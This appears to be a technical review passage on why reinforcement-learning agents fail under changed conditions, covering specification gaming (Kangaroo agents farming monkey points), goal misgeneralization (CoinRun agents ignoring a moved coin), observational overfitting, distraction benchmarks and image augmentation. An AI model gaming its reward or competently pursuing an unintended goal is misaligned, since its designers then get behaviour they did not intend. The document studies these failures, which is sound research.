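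The agent's mistakes are more informative than its score. In Pong, the paddle is 16 pixels tall, so its centre has to be within about 8 pixels of the ball. Take an agent that gives the ball a weight of 0.1 and the opponent a weight of 0.9. In normal play, if the opponent is 4 pixels away from the ball's height, the agent's error is only 3.6 pixels and it returns the shot. If a lazy opponent stands at height 60 while the ball arrives at 120, the agent moves to

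$$0.1 \cdot 120 + 0.9 \cdot 60 = 66$$

and misses by 54 pixels. With equal weights it would move to 90 and still miss by 30, so even partial reliance can lose every such point. In both cases the agent errs towards the opponent. An agent that followed the ball but found the picture confusing would have no reason to err in that direction. With an opponent that moves at random, b and e vary independently, and an experimenter can estimate both weights from far fewer frames than ordinary play would require.

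OCCAM's agents, which were also trained only on normal Pong but whose input shows objects on a blank background, scored 20 against the lazy opponent and 21 against the hidden one, so an image network can play well under both changes without retraining. The agent that receives a list of object properties is the clearest case of a shortcut. Its score falls from 21 to −21 against a lazy opponent, even though every number it receives stays within the normal range and only their combination is new. For the agents that learn from ordinary frames, reliance on the opponent is the most likely explanation, but its strength seems to vary between training runs and set-ups, since PPO's average score against the lazy opponent was −12.6 in the 2024 HackAtari tests and −4.4 in those of Blüml and colleagues.

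Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions would not work well on agents with memory, because what an agent remembers from one change can affect its response to the next. Clearing the memory and starting a new episode for each change avoids this problem.

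## How this differs from specification gaming and goal misgeneralization

Delfosse and colleagues call the Pong agent's reliance on its opponent "goal misalignment". Under stricter definitions, the same agent may have no wrong goal, only an unreliable way of locating the ball. The label affects the choice of remedy, because correcting the reward fixes specification gaming, separating the intended goal from a wrong one in training fixes goal misgeneralization, and varying the scenery fixes observational overfitting.

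In specification gaming, a flawed reward favours behaviour the designer did not intend, and the agent scores highly by doing it. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct, but more than one goal fits it during training, and the agent competently pursues the wrong one when the situation changes. In observational overfitting, the agent relies on features of its observations that are irrelevant to the task, and its performance falls when they change.

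Two questions separate the clear cases.

| Failure | What went wrong | Does the behaviour score well under the training reward? | Does competence survive the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | The reward | Yes | The failure appears without any change |
| Goal misgeneralization | The goal the agent carries into new situations | Not after the change | Yes |
| Observational overfitting | The features the agent uses to perceive its situation | Not after the change | Usually not |

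An experimenter can read an agent's reward off the score, but competence is harder to measure. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) compare two explanations of an agent's route, that it pursues some reward or that it follows a fixed rule for reacting to what it sees. If the agent earns little reward but the goal-seeking explanation makes its route more probable, they call the failure goal misgeneralization. They tested this on artificial routes through a small grid. For routes that led to the goal's old position, the negative log probability, where lower means more probable, was 14.1 under goal-seeking and 30 under a fixed rule. For routes that wandered at random unless they met a memorized path, the figures were 72 and 69. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

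Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use a less formal standard. In the new situation, the agent must behave as if it were solving some other task well. It must also still be capable of the intended task, meaning that it could learn the task with a little more training. One of their examples is an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order and has learned to follow an expert guide. When they turned the agent's input image upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they call capability misgeneralization. When they replaced the expert with a guide that took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it and collected repeated penalties, which they count as goal misgeneralization.

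### Kangaroo and the price of a monkey

In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo starts on the bottom floor and has to climb to the top, where monkeys hold her joey captive. She also earns points by punching monkeys, and over an episode these add up to more than the points for rescuing the joey. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and fight. Their image-based agents, and their object-based agents without human guidance, earned fairly high scores but did not complete the level.

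Fighting is specification gaming because it scores well under the training reward in the unaltered game. Better vision would not help, since an agent that recognized every object would still earn more reward by fighting. The researchers instead added a reward based on the kangaroo's distance from the joey, and agents trained with it completed the level.

The faulty reward may not fully explain the failure, because the HackAtari agents trained without monkeys or coconuts did not learn to reach the joey either. Rewarding agents for getting closer to the joey worked, but it also makes the joey easier to find, so this result does not show how much of the problem came from the points for fighting monkeys. Whether the fighting counts as specification gaming also depends on what the designer wanted, since a researcher interested only in the highest possible score would not object to it.

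The other failures can still occur when the reward is faulty. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that designers can specify a goal imperfectly and the agent can then generalize badly from it.

### CoinRun with the coin moved

CoinRun correctly rewards agents only for reaching the coin, but the goal is ambiguous because the coin is always by the right-hand wall in training. Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 standard levels for 200 million steps, then tested them with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still handling the obstacles competently. Varying the layout and scenery in training did not prevent this because the coin's position stayed the same.

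An agent that ignores the coin often runs into it by accident, so the success rate should be compared with a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on solving this problem, reports that a normally trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. Better avoidance of monsters and lava could explain the difference. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and found that agents earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it, so the coin may have influenced them somewhat.

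Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomization reduced it further. Langosco and colleagues counted deaths and stuck agents separately from agents that reached the end without the coin, so that a loss of competence would not be mistaken for a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins spread over only the last 20 per cent of the level could also collect coins anywhere else in it.

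The agent's wrong goal could have been to move right or to reach the wall. To tell which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. But the critic assigned its highest value to positions just before the wall, and in 950 test images the presence of a coin made no significant difference to its estimates. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, although they shared a convolutional network.

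Two per cent is not a general threshold. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few informative levels may not be enough. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, and a policy is perfect except on a share α of training levels, where the wrong goal leads it astray. Its average loss is at most α. If training stops within ε of the best possible return, and

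$$\alpha \le \varepsilon$$

then the policy with the wrong goal is an acceptable result. With α = 0.02, fixing the goal would raise the average return by no more than 0.02. The same arithmetic applies to a policy that fails on those levels because it follows a clock or a background.

They tested this with a simulated mouse in three grid mazes. Under ordinary training, agents kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of levels distinguished it from the right one in two of the mazes, and about 1 per cent in the third. To rule out incompetence, they scored the agents on the wrong goal, such as reaching the corner where the cheese usually lay, and the agents did well. An alternative training method favours levels with high regret, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, all versions of this method produced the right goal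 when only 1 per cent of levels distinguished the two goals. But in the most complex maze, poor estimates of regret made one version do worse than ordinary training.

### A racing agent that stops and one that takes the wrong lane

When a video replaced the grass, Tang and colleagues' ten-patch racing agent could no longer pick out the part of the picture it needed, and the car stopped. The road, the steering and the reward had not changed, so the reward was not at fault. The agent also did not drive skilfully to some other destination. Ko and Ok's agents for Chaser, a maze game, are a similar case. They lost about 85 per cent of their score on new backgrounds, although the score alone does not show what they were doing instead.

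The racing agent also shows that the categories can overlap. When it drove along the fake lane beside the road, its reward was still correct and it could still drive, so its behaviour fits a wrong goal, such as "follow a lane". But the cause was probably the same in both tests, since the agent selected the wrong parts of the picture each time. Goal misgeneralization is a pattern of behaviour that observational overfitting can cause, if the perceptual error leaves the agent something coherent to do.

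However, an agent can pursue a wrong goal without making a perceptual error. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a proof that starts with two goals that have the same best policies in every training situation but diverge sharply elsewhere. The agent in the proof has a correct model of the world but pursues the wrong goal well everywhere. In training, it behaves exactly as the right goal requires, so training that judges only this behaviour may produce such an agent. It would see the moved coin and still run past it.

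### The dispute over the Pong agent

Delfosse and colleagues define goal misalignment as optimizing a side-goal that agrees with the target goal during training but not at test time, and describe it as reinforcement learning's form of shortcut learning. The HackAtari paper equates shortcut learning in deep reinforcement learning with goal misgeneralization and gives both Pong and CoinRun as examples. By 2025, Delfosse and colleagues were using "misaligned policies" for any policy that relies on shortcuts.

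A reasonable argument supports this usage. Pong's reward is correct, and "keep level with the opponent's paddle" is a goal that earned high reward throughout training. When the opponent stands still, an agent that moves level with it and misses the ball is still achieving this goal. The agent also keeps some ability to play, since PPO's average of −12.6 against the lazy opponent is well above the −20.1 that Delfosse and colleagues measured for random play. Shah and colleagues interpret some perceptual shortcuts as goals. One of their examples is an image classifier that labels any animal in snow a wolf. They describe it as having the misgeneralized goal of detecting snow, and following a paddle could count as a goal in the same sense.

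The case for the narrower usage is stronger when the opponent is invisible. The agents then play at about the level of random policies, so they don't show the retained competence that Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues require. An agent that couldn't see the opponent would be helpless whether its goal was to follow the opponent or to reach the ball, using the opponent to find it. Counting every cue as a goal would also make the category too broad to be useful. An agent that jumps when the clock shows 12 would have the goal of jumping at 12, and almost any failure of perception could be redescribed in this way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues reserve the term "goal misgeneralization" for shortcut reward functions, as opposed to shortcut policies.

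The narrower usage also separates failures with different consequences. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad situations, while an incompetent agent causes only accidents. The sphere-visiting agent did far worse than a random policy when it followed the bad guide, whereas the Pong agent did no worse than random play in either altered game.

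Saying that the Pong agent relied on a spurious cue leaves open whether it also had a wrong goal. The game score is not enough to tell, but two other measurements would help. One is the distance between the paddles when the opponent stands still. If the agent keeps its paddle level with the opponent's wherever the opponent stops, it is competently pursuing the proposed goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made this check in their mazes. The other is how quickly the agent learns to follow the ball after the change, compared with an untrained network. This matters because Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is still capable of the intended task.

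### Cue or goal?

In some cases, even a complete record of an agent's behaviour would not be enough to tell whether it was following a misleading cue or pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The agent might have been trying to reach yellow things, or it might have been trying to reach the line and identifying lines by their colour, and either would produce the same route.

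Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the cause by training more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal through a single, arbitrary colour channel of the image. Yellow is a mixture of red and green light, so an agent that relied on the green channel would respond to a yellow gem but barely detect a red line, which would look like a preference for yellow. Retraining with only a different random seed could also change the preference.

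Consistent choices do not rule out a perceptual explanation. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape, and trained some of these agents on two goals in succession. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. A model that assigned each object one score per agent correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73 per cent of held-out pairs. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences, although training had never required them to choose between rewarded objects.

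These preferences largely followed how easily the network learned each feature. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the yellow-gem result. In a simplified version of Brown and Young's model, where all values start at zero and no feature is mistaken for another, training on one goal gives another object the relative value

$$\frac{\text{value of new object}}{\text{value of training goal}} = \frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{shared features}} s_i^2}{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{goal features}} s_i^2}$$

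where s_i is the salience of feature i, which determines how quickly the agent comes to value it. Suppose the goal is a red cross, and the cross shape has a salience of 2 and the colour red a salience of 1. A blue cross then gets 4/5 of the goal's value and a red ring gets 1/5. The agent will seem to want crosses, but only because shape is the more salient feature. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, so their results do not show how much an individual agent's preferences would change on retraining, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek found could happen. Training history also mattered, since values learned for the first goal persisted after training on the second.

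Both faults can also appear in one episode. In another game that Langosco and colleagues adapted, the agent collects keys and earns reward only for opening chests. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. This suggests that it had learned the wrong goal. The screen also displays collected keys in its top right corner, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. It had apparently mistaken the display for part of the maze. This perceptual error affected its behavior only because it was pursuing keys.

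Some agents plan by proposing targets and then estimating whether they can reach them. For these agents, better estimates can address failures of both capability and goals. Whether a target is reachable depends on what the agent can do, so more accurate estimates make it more competent. They also make it less likely to choose a bad target. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the division between goals and capabilities as a sensible abstraction from behaviour, but does not build on it.

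## Benchmarks that change only the appearance of a task

Some tests change only the images the agent sees and keep the rules, layout and reward the same, as in Song and colleagues' model, in which one task can have many appearances. Moving the coin in CoinRun, by contrast, changes where the reward is.

*KAGE-Bench*, a benchmark built on a simple platform game, comes with a proof of what such a test can isolate. Suppose a visual setting ξ turns state s into image o with probability O_ξ(o | s), and a policy without memory answers with action a with probability π(a | o). In state s, the agent then acts according to

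$$\pi_\xi(a\mid s)=\sum_o \pi(a\mid o)\,O_\xi(o\mid s)$$

and its expected return equals that of a player who sees the state directly and follows π_ξ. An agent that jumps at the edge of a pit 90 per cent of the time against a dark background and 20 per cent of the time against a light one therefore amounts to two players of different skill at the same game. Any difference in return comes from what the agent does, because the task is no harder. The proof leaves open whether the agent lost a cue it relied on or was just thrown by an unfamiliar picture.

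### Driving videos behind Atari games

In *Natural Environment Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wu and Pineau (2018) replaced the black background of 16 Atari games with videos of cars being driven. They played consecutive frames so that the background moved naturally. Agents saw the videos throughout training and were tested with clips from the same set of 840.

The agents failed completely in some games, but their scores fell only a little in others. As a control, the researchers filled the background with random noise that changed every frame. In Amidar, PPO played nearly as well with noise as with plain black but much worse with video, so the changing pixels alone did not explain the difficulty. In Beam Rider, either noise or video was enough to prevent good play.

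Replacing the floor with the same videos hardly affected four simulated robots. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the whole image with noise, and PPO learned equally good policies without any information about the robot. The agents had probably been repeating a sequence of movements without using the image, and an agent that does this will pass any test that changes only appearance. The researchers left these tasks out of their benchmark and recommended pure noise as a check for such policies.

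### Cameras, colours and backgrounds

*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) extends the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated tasks such as swinging up a pole or making a two-legged figure walk. In the original tasks, the lighting and background never change, so every change in the picture is relevant to the task. The extension adds three kinds of distraction, including camera and colour changes whose strength β ranges from 0 to 1.

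| Distraction | What changes | Easy | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Viewing angles shift by up to 90° × β, and the distance also varies | Up to 9° | Up to 18° |
| Colour | Each colour channel moves by up to β, where the full range is 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Background | Video clips replace the sky | 4 clips | 8 clips |

Each distraction can stay fixed for an episode or change smoothly from frame to frame.

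Agents trained on clean images coped better with new colours than with changes to the camera or background. The best methods lost half their score at a colour strength of 0.6, at a camera strength of 0.2, or when a video was blended into the background at less than 10 per cent opacity.

The benchmark applies all three distractions at once, in both training and testing, and together they lower scores more than their separate effects suggest. With moving distractions at the easy level, agents trained with a Q-learning method and random cropping kept 80 per cent of their clean score under camera changes alone, 97 per cent under colour changes and 87 per cent under new backgrounds. If these effects were independent, the agents would have kept 68 per cent under all three combined, but they kept only 42 per cent. At the medium level they kept 13 per cent, barely more than agents whose camera faced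 backwards and showed nothing relevant to the task.

### Training in one scene and testing in others

*Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) introduced the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, which uses tasks from the same control suite. Agents train in one unaltered scene and are then tested in four ways. Two tests, one easy and one hard, randomize the colours of the background, floor and robot. The other two use video. The easy version replaces only the sky, while the hard version replaces the entire background, including the ground, according to *StarWM* (2026).

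Scores are much lower with the hard videos than with the easy ones. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) lists results for DrQ, a version of soft actor-critic that trains on slightly shifted images. In a walking task, DrQ scored 520 out of 1,000 with the hard colour changes, 682 with the easy videos and 121 with the hard videos. In a task where a finger spins an object, it scored 776, 533 and 38 respectively.

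Hansen and Wang conjecture that observational overfitting causes the poor results on the hard videos. For the walker, part of the loss may instead come from removing the floor, which the agent may need to see even though the physics stays the same. Stone and colleagues kept the floor visible in the walking tasks because they considered it relevant. The missing floor is a less convincing explanation for the finger task, where Stone and colleagues made the floor mostly transparent and DrQ lost even more.

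*RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) widens the range of tasks to include driving, indoor navigation, robot arms and a robot hand. Agents again train in one fixed scene. For the robot arms, the mildest test changes the background, a harder one adds moving light and recolours the arm, and the hardest adds a video. The driving tests use rain, wet roads and poor light to make the picture progressively less like the training scene.

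The benchmark also includes new road layouts and new robot bodies. Yuan and colleagues note that these changes can alter the available actions and their consequences, so a lower score on these tests is not due only to a failure of vision. All the algorithms did poorly in tunnels and roundabouts after training on highways. In the weather tests, DrQ seemed to generalize somewhat, but the researchers suspect that it drew actions from the same distribution whatever the image showed, much like the robots that learned from noise.

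### KAGE-Bench varies one factor at a time

In *KAGE-Bench*, the agent runs to the right through a side-scrolling course. It earns reward for covering new ground and loses reward for elapsed time, jumping and failing to advance. An episode succeeds if the agent covers 490 units, nearly the whole course. The benchmark has 34 pairs of training and test settings in six groups, and the settings in each pair differ in one visual factor. The table gives averages for PPO agents, with ten training runs per pair.

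| Factor | Pairs | Success, training setting | Success, test setting | Distance lost (%) | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters, such as hue or blurring into blocks | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 12 | 448 |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 21 | 501 |
| Colour of the course | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 4 | 161 |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 30 | 818 |
| Distractors, such as extra characters | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 4 | 129 |
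| Agent's appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 2 | 116 |

Filters lower the success rate the most, but new backgrounds lower the return the most. With a filter, the agent usually keeps running and collects most of the reward for progress but doesn't reach the finish. With some of the new backgrounds, it gets stuck early and accumulates penalties. The table below shows the difference more clearly for individual pairs. Each cell gives the result in the training setting, then in the test setting.

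| Training setting | Test setting | Success | Distance | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black background | Noise background | 0.90, 0.01 | 456, 124 | −111, −1,979 |
| Black background | Purple, lime and indigo | 0.90, 0.01 | 457, 177 | −104, −1,715 |
| Red, green and blue backgrounds | Purple, lime and indigo | 0.80, 0.65 | 415, 407 | −290, −341 |
| One background image | Another image | 0.94, 0.85 | 498, 491 | −28, −198 |
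| Normal colours | Greyscale | 1.00, 0.02 | 499, 436 | −9, −603 |
| No distractors | Seven shapes identical to the agent | 0.75, 0.06 | 405, 354 | −200, −618 |
| No distractors | Characters with 27 designs | 0.80, 0.80 | 407, 407 | −219, −219 |

In greyscale, the agents still covered 87 per cent of their usual distance but almost never finished, so measuring distance alone would make the effect seem mild.

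A high success rate can also mislead. A policy that always presses "right" and "jump" succeeds in 59 per cent of episodes without using the screen image, more often than the trained agents did in any of the nine filter tests. Its return is about −5,000 because every jump is penalised. Pressing buttons at random never succeeds but gets a higher return, −3,892.

The average for backgrounds also combines two very different results. Agents lost at least 92 per cent of their success rate in all five pairs with a plain black training background, but at most 19 per cent in the other five. After training on black, agents succeeded in 1 per cent of episodes with purple, lime and indigo backgrounds, compared with 65 per cent after training on red, green and blue. Agents trained with even a single background image coped fairly well with a different one, perhaps because one image already contains many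 colours and edges.

The ranking of factors may not hold in general. The researchers chose the pairs after a trial run with the same PPO set-up, deliberately mixing severe and mild gaps, and the finding about the colour of the course is based on only one pair. They also recorded the best value each run reached at any point in training, separately for each measure. Finding those points requires the test scores, which would not be available in practical use, so an agent there would probably do worse than these figures suggest.

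### Learning under clutter and transferring from clean images

These benchmarks use two protocols that test different things. Zhang and colleagues included distractors during training, as Stone and colleagues did in their main benchmark. This protocol tests whether an agent can learn a task despite the distractors, and the natural comparison is an agent trained and tested on clean images. The generalization gap is of little use if the same videos appear in both training and testing.

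The other protocol trains an agent on clean images, or a narrow range of images, and then changes how the scene looks. It tests transfer by comparing the same agent's scores before and after the change. The DMControl Generalization Benchmark, RL-ViGen and KAGE-Bench use this protocol.

Stone and colleagues tried both protocols and got different results. As they added training videos, the training set became harder to learn from and agents scored worse on it, but they scored better on unseen videos, up to a point. For agents trained without distractions, it made no difference whether the distractions at test moved or stayed still. Agents trained with changing cameras or backgrounds did better when these moved, possibly because each frame then added variety.

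Some studies still train agents on clean images and test them with distractions, while others include distractors in training, so scores on the same control tasks are not always comparable. In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) trained on clean images and tested seven types of distraction. They point out that methods for learning distractor-invariant world models typically need to see distractors in training or adapt to them at test time. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained with distractors from the Distracting Control Suite and also examined how their method responded to unseen ones.

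If distractors appear in both training and testing, it matters whether the test reuses the training clips. *Segment to Focus* (2026), which studies learning from recorded behaviour, uses separate clips for training and testing and describes this as stricter than the standard protocol. It also renders every recording with and without distractors. Both versions contain the same actions, so differences in the demonstrated behaviour cannot explain a performance gap between them.

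### Why a random video is not a misleading timer

An unrelated video gives the agent no reason to use it. The one-number example from the formal account makes the contrast with a timer explicit. The right action is s, the agent chooses k₁s + k₂x, and x is the irrelevant input. If x is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1, the average training error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(k_1-1)^2 + k_2^2\big]$$

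Any weight on x adds to the error, so gradient descent removes that weight. If x is always zero, like a plain black background, k₂ has no effect during training and keeps its initial value. If x copies s, as a timer nearly does on a familiar level, training can increase k₂. The table shows the results when the weights start at (0, 0.4) and x becomes an unrelated number n at test time.

| Irrelevant input in training | Weights after training | Action at test |
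|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, like a random video | (1, 0) | s |
| Always zero, like a black background | (1, 0.4) | s + 0.4n |
| Copy of s, like a timer | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.3s + 0.7n |

In the second row, the agent has learned the task correctly but has never had to ignore the extra input. In the third, it has learned to use the wrong input. Testing an agent trained on clean backgrounds with a new video background mainly detects the second problem. A good result does not rule out the third, because an agent could ignore moving clouds and still time its jumps by the clock. Detecting that requires a cue that tracks progress during training but not at test time.

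The first row assumes unlimited experience. Real videos are also harder to ignore than independent numbers because their frames follow one another predictably, and methods that learn by looking for consistency over time can focus on that pattern. *StarWM* therefore includes a separate test with visual clutter but no coherent motion.

A background video is unrelated to reward only if the benchmark's designers make it so. Stone and colleagues start each episode at a random frame of a randomly chosen clip. If every episode started at the first frame of the same clip, an agent could use the background to tell how much time had passed.

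## Image augmentation

An agent trained against one plain background has no need to learn to ignore others. Image augmentation adds variety by editing the recorded frames. The training algorithm makes altered copies of a frame, for example by shifting it, recolouring it or blending it with a photograph, and requires the same action or value for every copy. Features that vary between the copies then no longer help to predict that action or value.

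In the one-number example, the right action is s and the irrelevant input is a copy of s on the training level, so gradient descent from zero gives each input a weight of ½. Suppose an augmentation reverses the sign of the irrelevant input in a random half of the frames. That input is then as uninformative as an unrelated video, and the only minimum of the average error is (1, 0). The augmentation has the same effect as adding a second training level with w = −1, without anyone having to build it. If a milder augmentation only adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the irrelevant input, the minimum is the same, but gradient descent removes the shortcut about 400 times more slowly than it learns the right action on the training level.

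### Small shifts and faster learning

The most widely used augmentation, random shifts, was meant to help agents learn from less experience. In *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020) trained soft actor-critic (SAC) on images of simulated robots, using encoders with between 220,000 and 2.4 million parameters. The larger encoders scored worse, a sign of overfitting. Their method, DrQ, pads each 84-by-84-pixel frame with four pixels on every side, then cuts out a random 84-by-84 window, which shifts the picture by up to four pixels in each direction. With these shifts, all the encoders did about equally well.

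DrQ also averages the value target over K shifted copies of the next frame s′:

$$y = r + \gamma\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q\big(f(s',\nu_k),\,a_k\big)$$

Here f(s′, ν_k) is the next frame after random shift ν_k, and a_k is the action the policy picks for that copy. If the errors on different copies were independent, averaging would divide their variance by K. The method also makes M shifted copies of the current frame and trains the value estimates for all of them towards the same target. The main experiments on simulated robots used K = M = 2.

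*Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee et al., 2020) introduced RAD, which simply feeds altered frames to an existing algorithm. It applies the same alteration to all the frames in a stack, so the agent can still see motion. After 500,000 steps of a walking task, SAC scored 42 without augmentation and 918 with it, close to the 948 of an agent that received exact joint positions and velocities. Random cropping both moves the picture and hides its edges. When Laskin and colleagues tested these effects separately, moving the picture produced the benefit and hiding the edges did little.

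In Atari games, Kostrikov and colleagues combined image shifts with small changes in brightness. This raised their Q-learning agent's median score over 26 games, measured after 100,000 steps, from 0.058 to 0.268, on a scale where random play is 0 and human play is 1. The following year, *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021), which introduced an improved version of their method called DrQ-v2, described such augmentation as essential to several algorithms that learn from images.

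All of these scores come from scenes that looked the same in training and testing, so they measure how efficiently an agent learns, not how well it copes with a new appearance. Hansen, Su and Wang (2021) measured both in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*. Their DrQ agents, trained to push a cube with a simulated robot arm, succeeded in 76 per cent of attempts in the training scene and 26 per cent with new colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions.

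### Changing colours and textures

Stronger augmentations alter the visual features that are likely to differ at test time. Random convolution passes the frame through a convolutional layer with random weights, which changes colours and textures but leaves objects roughly where they were. Network randomization adds a penalty on the difference between the encoder's features for the original and altered frames. Random overlay blends the frame with an unrelated image.

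Laskin and colleagues compared several augmentations on three Procgen games, training PPO on 200 levels and testing it on new ones.

| Game | None | Random crop | Random convolution | Colour jitter | Random coloured patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 4.3 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| StarPilot | 20.3 | 24.3 | 11.0 | 20.6 | 24.5 |
| Jumper | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.6 |

Random convolution cut the BigFish score by more than two thirds. No augmentation helped in Jumper, which Laskin and colleagues attribute to its new map layouts, since changing colours does not teach an agent to navigate an unfamiliar map. They then trained agents on CoinRun with half of its visual themes and tested them on the other half. In this test, random convolution, colour jitter and coloured patches helped more than cropping.

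### Why augmentation can destabilize Q-learning

Q-learning computes its target from the next frame, so randomly augmenting that frame makes the target vary with the augmentation. Suppose a move earns a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the network values the next frame at 100 in its original colours, 70 in one recoloured version and 120 in another. The target for the same move is then 100, 70.3 or 119.8. Errors in these targets enter the network's predictions, which are used to compute later targets, and learning can diverge.

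Hansen and colleagues identify a second problem, which they call over-regularization. The values of heavily altered frames are hard to predict, and if the network predicts them poorly, the resulting errors dominate the updates and damage its estimates for ordinary frames.

Their method, SVEA, augments the current frame but not the next one. It computes a single target and trains the predictions for both the original frame s and an altered copy s̃ towards it:

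$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar{Q}(s',a') \qquad L = \alpha\,\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2 + \beta\,\big(Q(\tilde{s},a)-y\big)^2$$

Here Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the network, and α and β are usually both ½. The policy trains only on unaltered frames (apart from DrQ's small shifts) and becomes more robust through the encoder it shares with the value estimate. Training still discourages the shortcut when half of the data is unaltered. In the one-number example, the loss on an equal mixture of original and sign-reversed inputs still has its only minimum at (1, 0).

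Across six augmentations and five control tasks, SVEA learned faster than DrQ with the same augmentation in 27 of the 30 combinations. DrQ could catch up by averaging over more copies, but this took about six times as much computing time.

The next table shows scores on the hard colour changes and the easy videos of the DMControl Generalization Benchmark.

| Task | DrQ, new colours | SVEA with convolution, new colours | SVEA with overlay, new colours | DrQ, video | SVEA with convolution, video | SVEA with overlay, video |
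|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 520 | 760 | 749 | 682 | 612 | 819 |
| Walker, stand | 770 | 942 | 933 | 873 | 795 | 961 |
| Cartpole, swing up | 586 | 837 | 832 | 485 | 606 | 782 |
| Ball in cup, catch | 365 | 961 | 959 | 318 | 659 | 871 |
| Finger, spin | 776 | 977 | 972 | 533 | 764 | 808 |

Random convolution and overlay both greatly improved performance with new colours. With video backgrounds, overlay helped in every task, but random convolution did worse on average than small shifts alone in both walker tasks. Overlay resembles a video background more than random convolution does, so the benefit depends on how closely the augmentation resembles the change at test time.

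In the cube-pushing task, adding random convolution directly to DrQ reduced success in the training scene from 76 to 13 per cent. SVEA with the same augmentation succeeded 72 per cent of the time in the training scene and 48 per cent in changed scenes, compared with DrQ's 26 per cent in changed scenes. In an easier task, reaching for a mark, DrQ with random convolution did better in the changed scenes (77 per cent) than in the training scene (59 per cent). Hansen and colleagues suspect this was because the agent had trained only on altered images.

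### A correction for policy-gradient methods

PPO has its own difficulty with augmentation. The ratio that it uses to limit policy changes divides an action's current probability by its probability when the agent took it. If an algorithm such as RAD alters the recorded frame o with a transformation f, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid f(o))}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid o)}$$

Before the first update, the old and new policies are identical, so the ratio should be 1. But if the policy gives "jump" a probability of 0.8 on the original frame and 0.4 on the recoloured one, the ratio is 0.5. With its usual settings, PPO stops discouraging a bad action once the ratio falls below 0.8. If the jump turned out badly, this frame would contribute no correction, as if the policy had already been corrected.

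Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, keep altered frames out of PPO's objective. Their method, DrAC, uses them only in two penalties:

$$J = J_{\text{PPO}} - \alpha_r\Big(\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid f(o))\big] + \big(V(o)-V(f(o))\big)^2\Big)$$

The first penalty measures how much the action probabilities differ between the original and altered frames, and the second does the same for the value estimates.

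The table gives average scores on new levels across the 16 Procgen games, with PPO at 100.

| Method | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| DrAC, best augmentation for each game | 138.1 |
| DrAC, augmentation chosen automatically | 139.7 |
| DrAC, random crop in every game | 132.7 |
| DrAC, augmentation chosen at random | 103.4 |
| DrAC, policy penalty only | 126.6 |
| DrAC, value penalty only | 115.4 |
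| RAD, best augmentation for each game | 131.3 |
| Network randomization | 78.0 |

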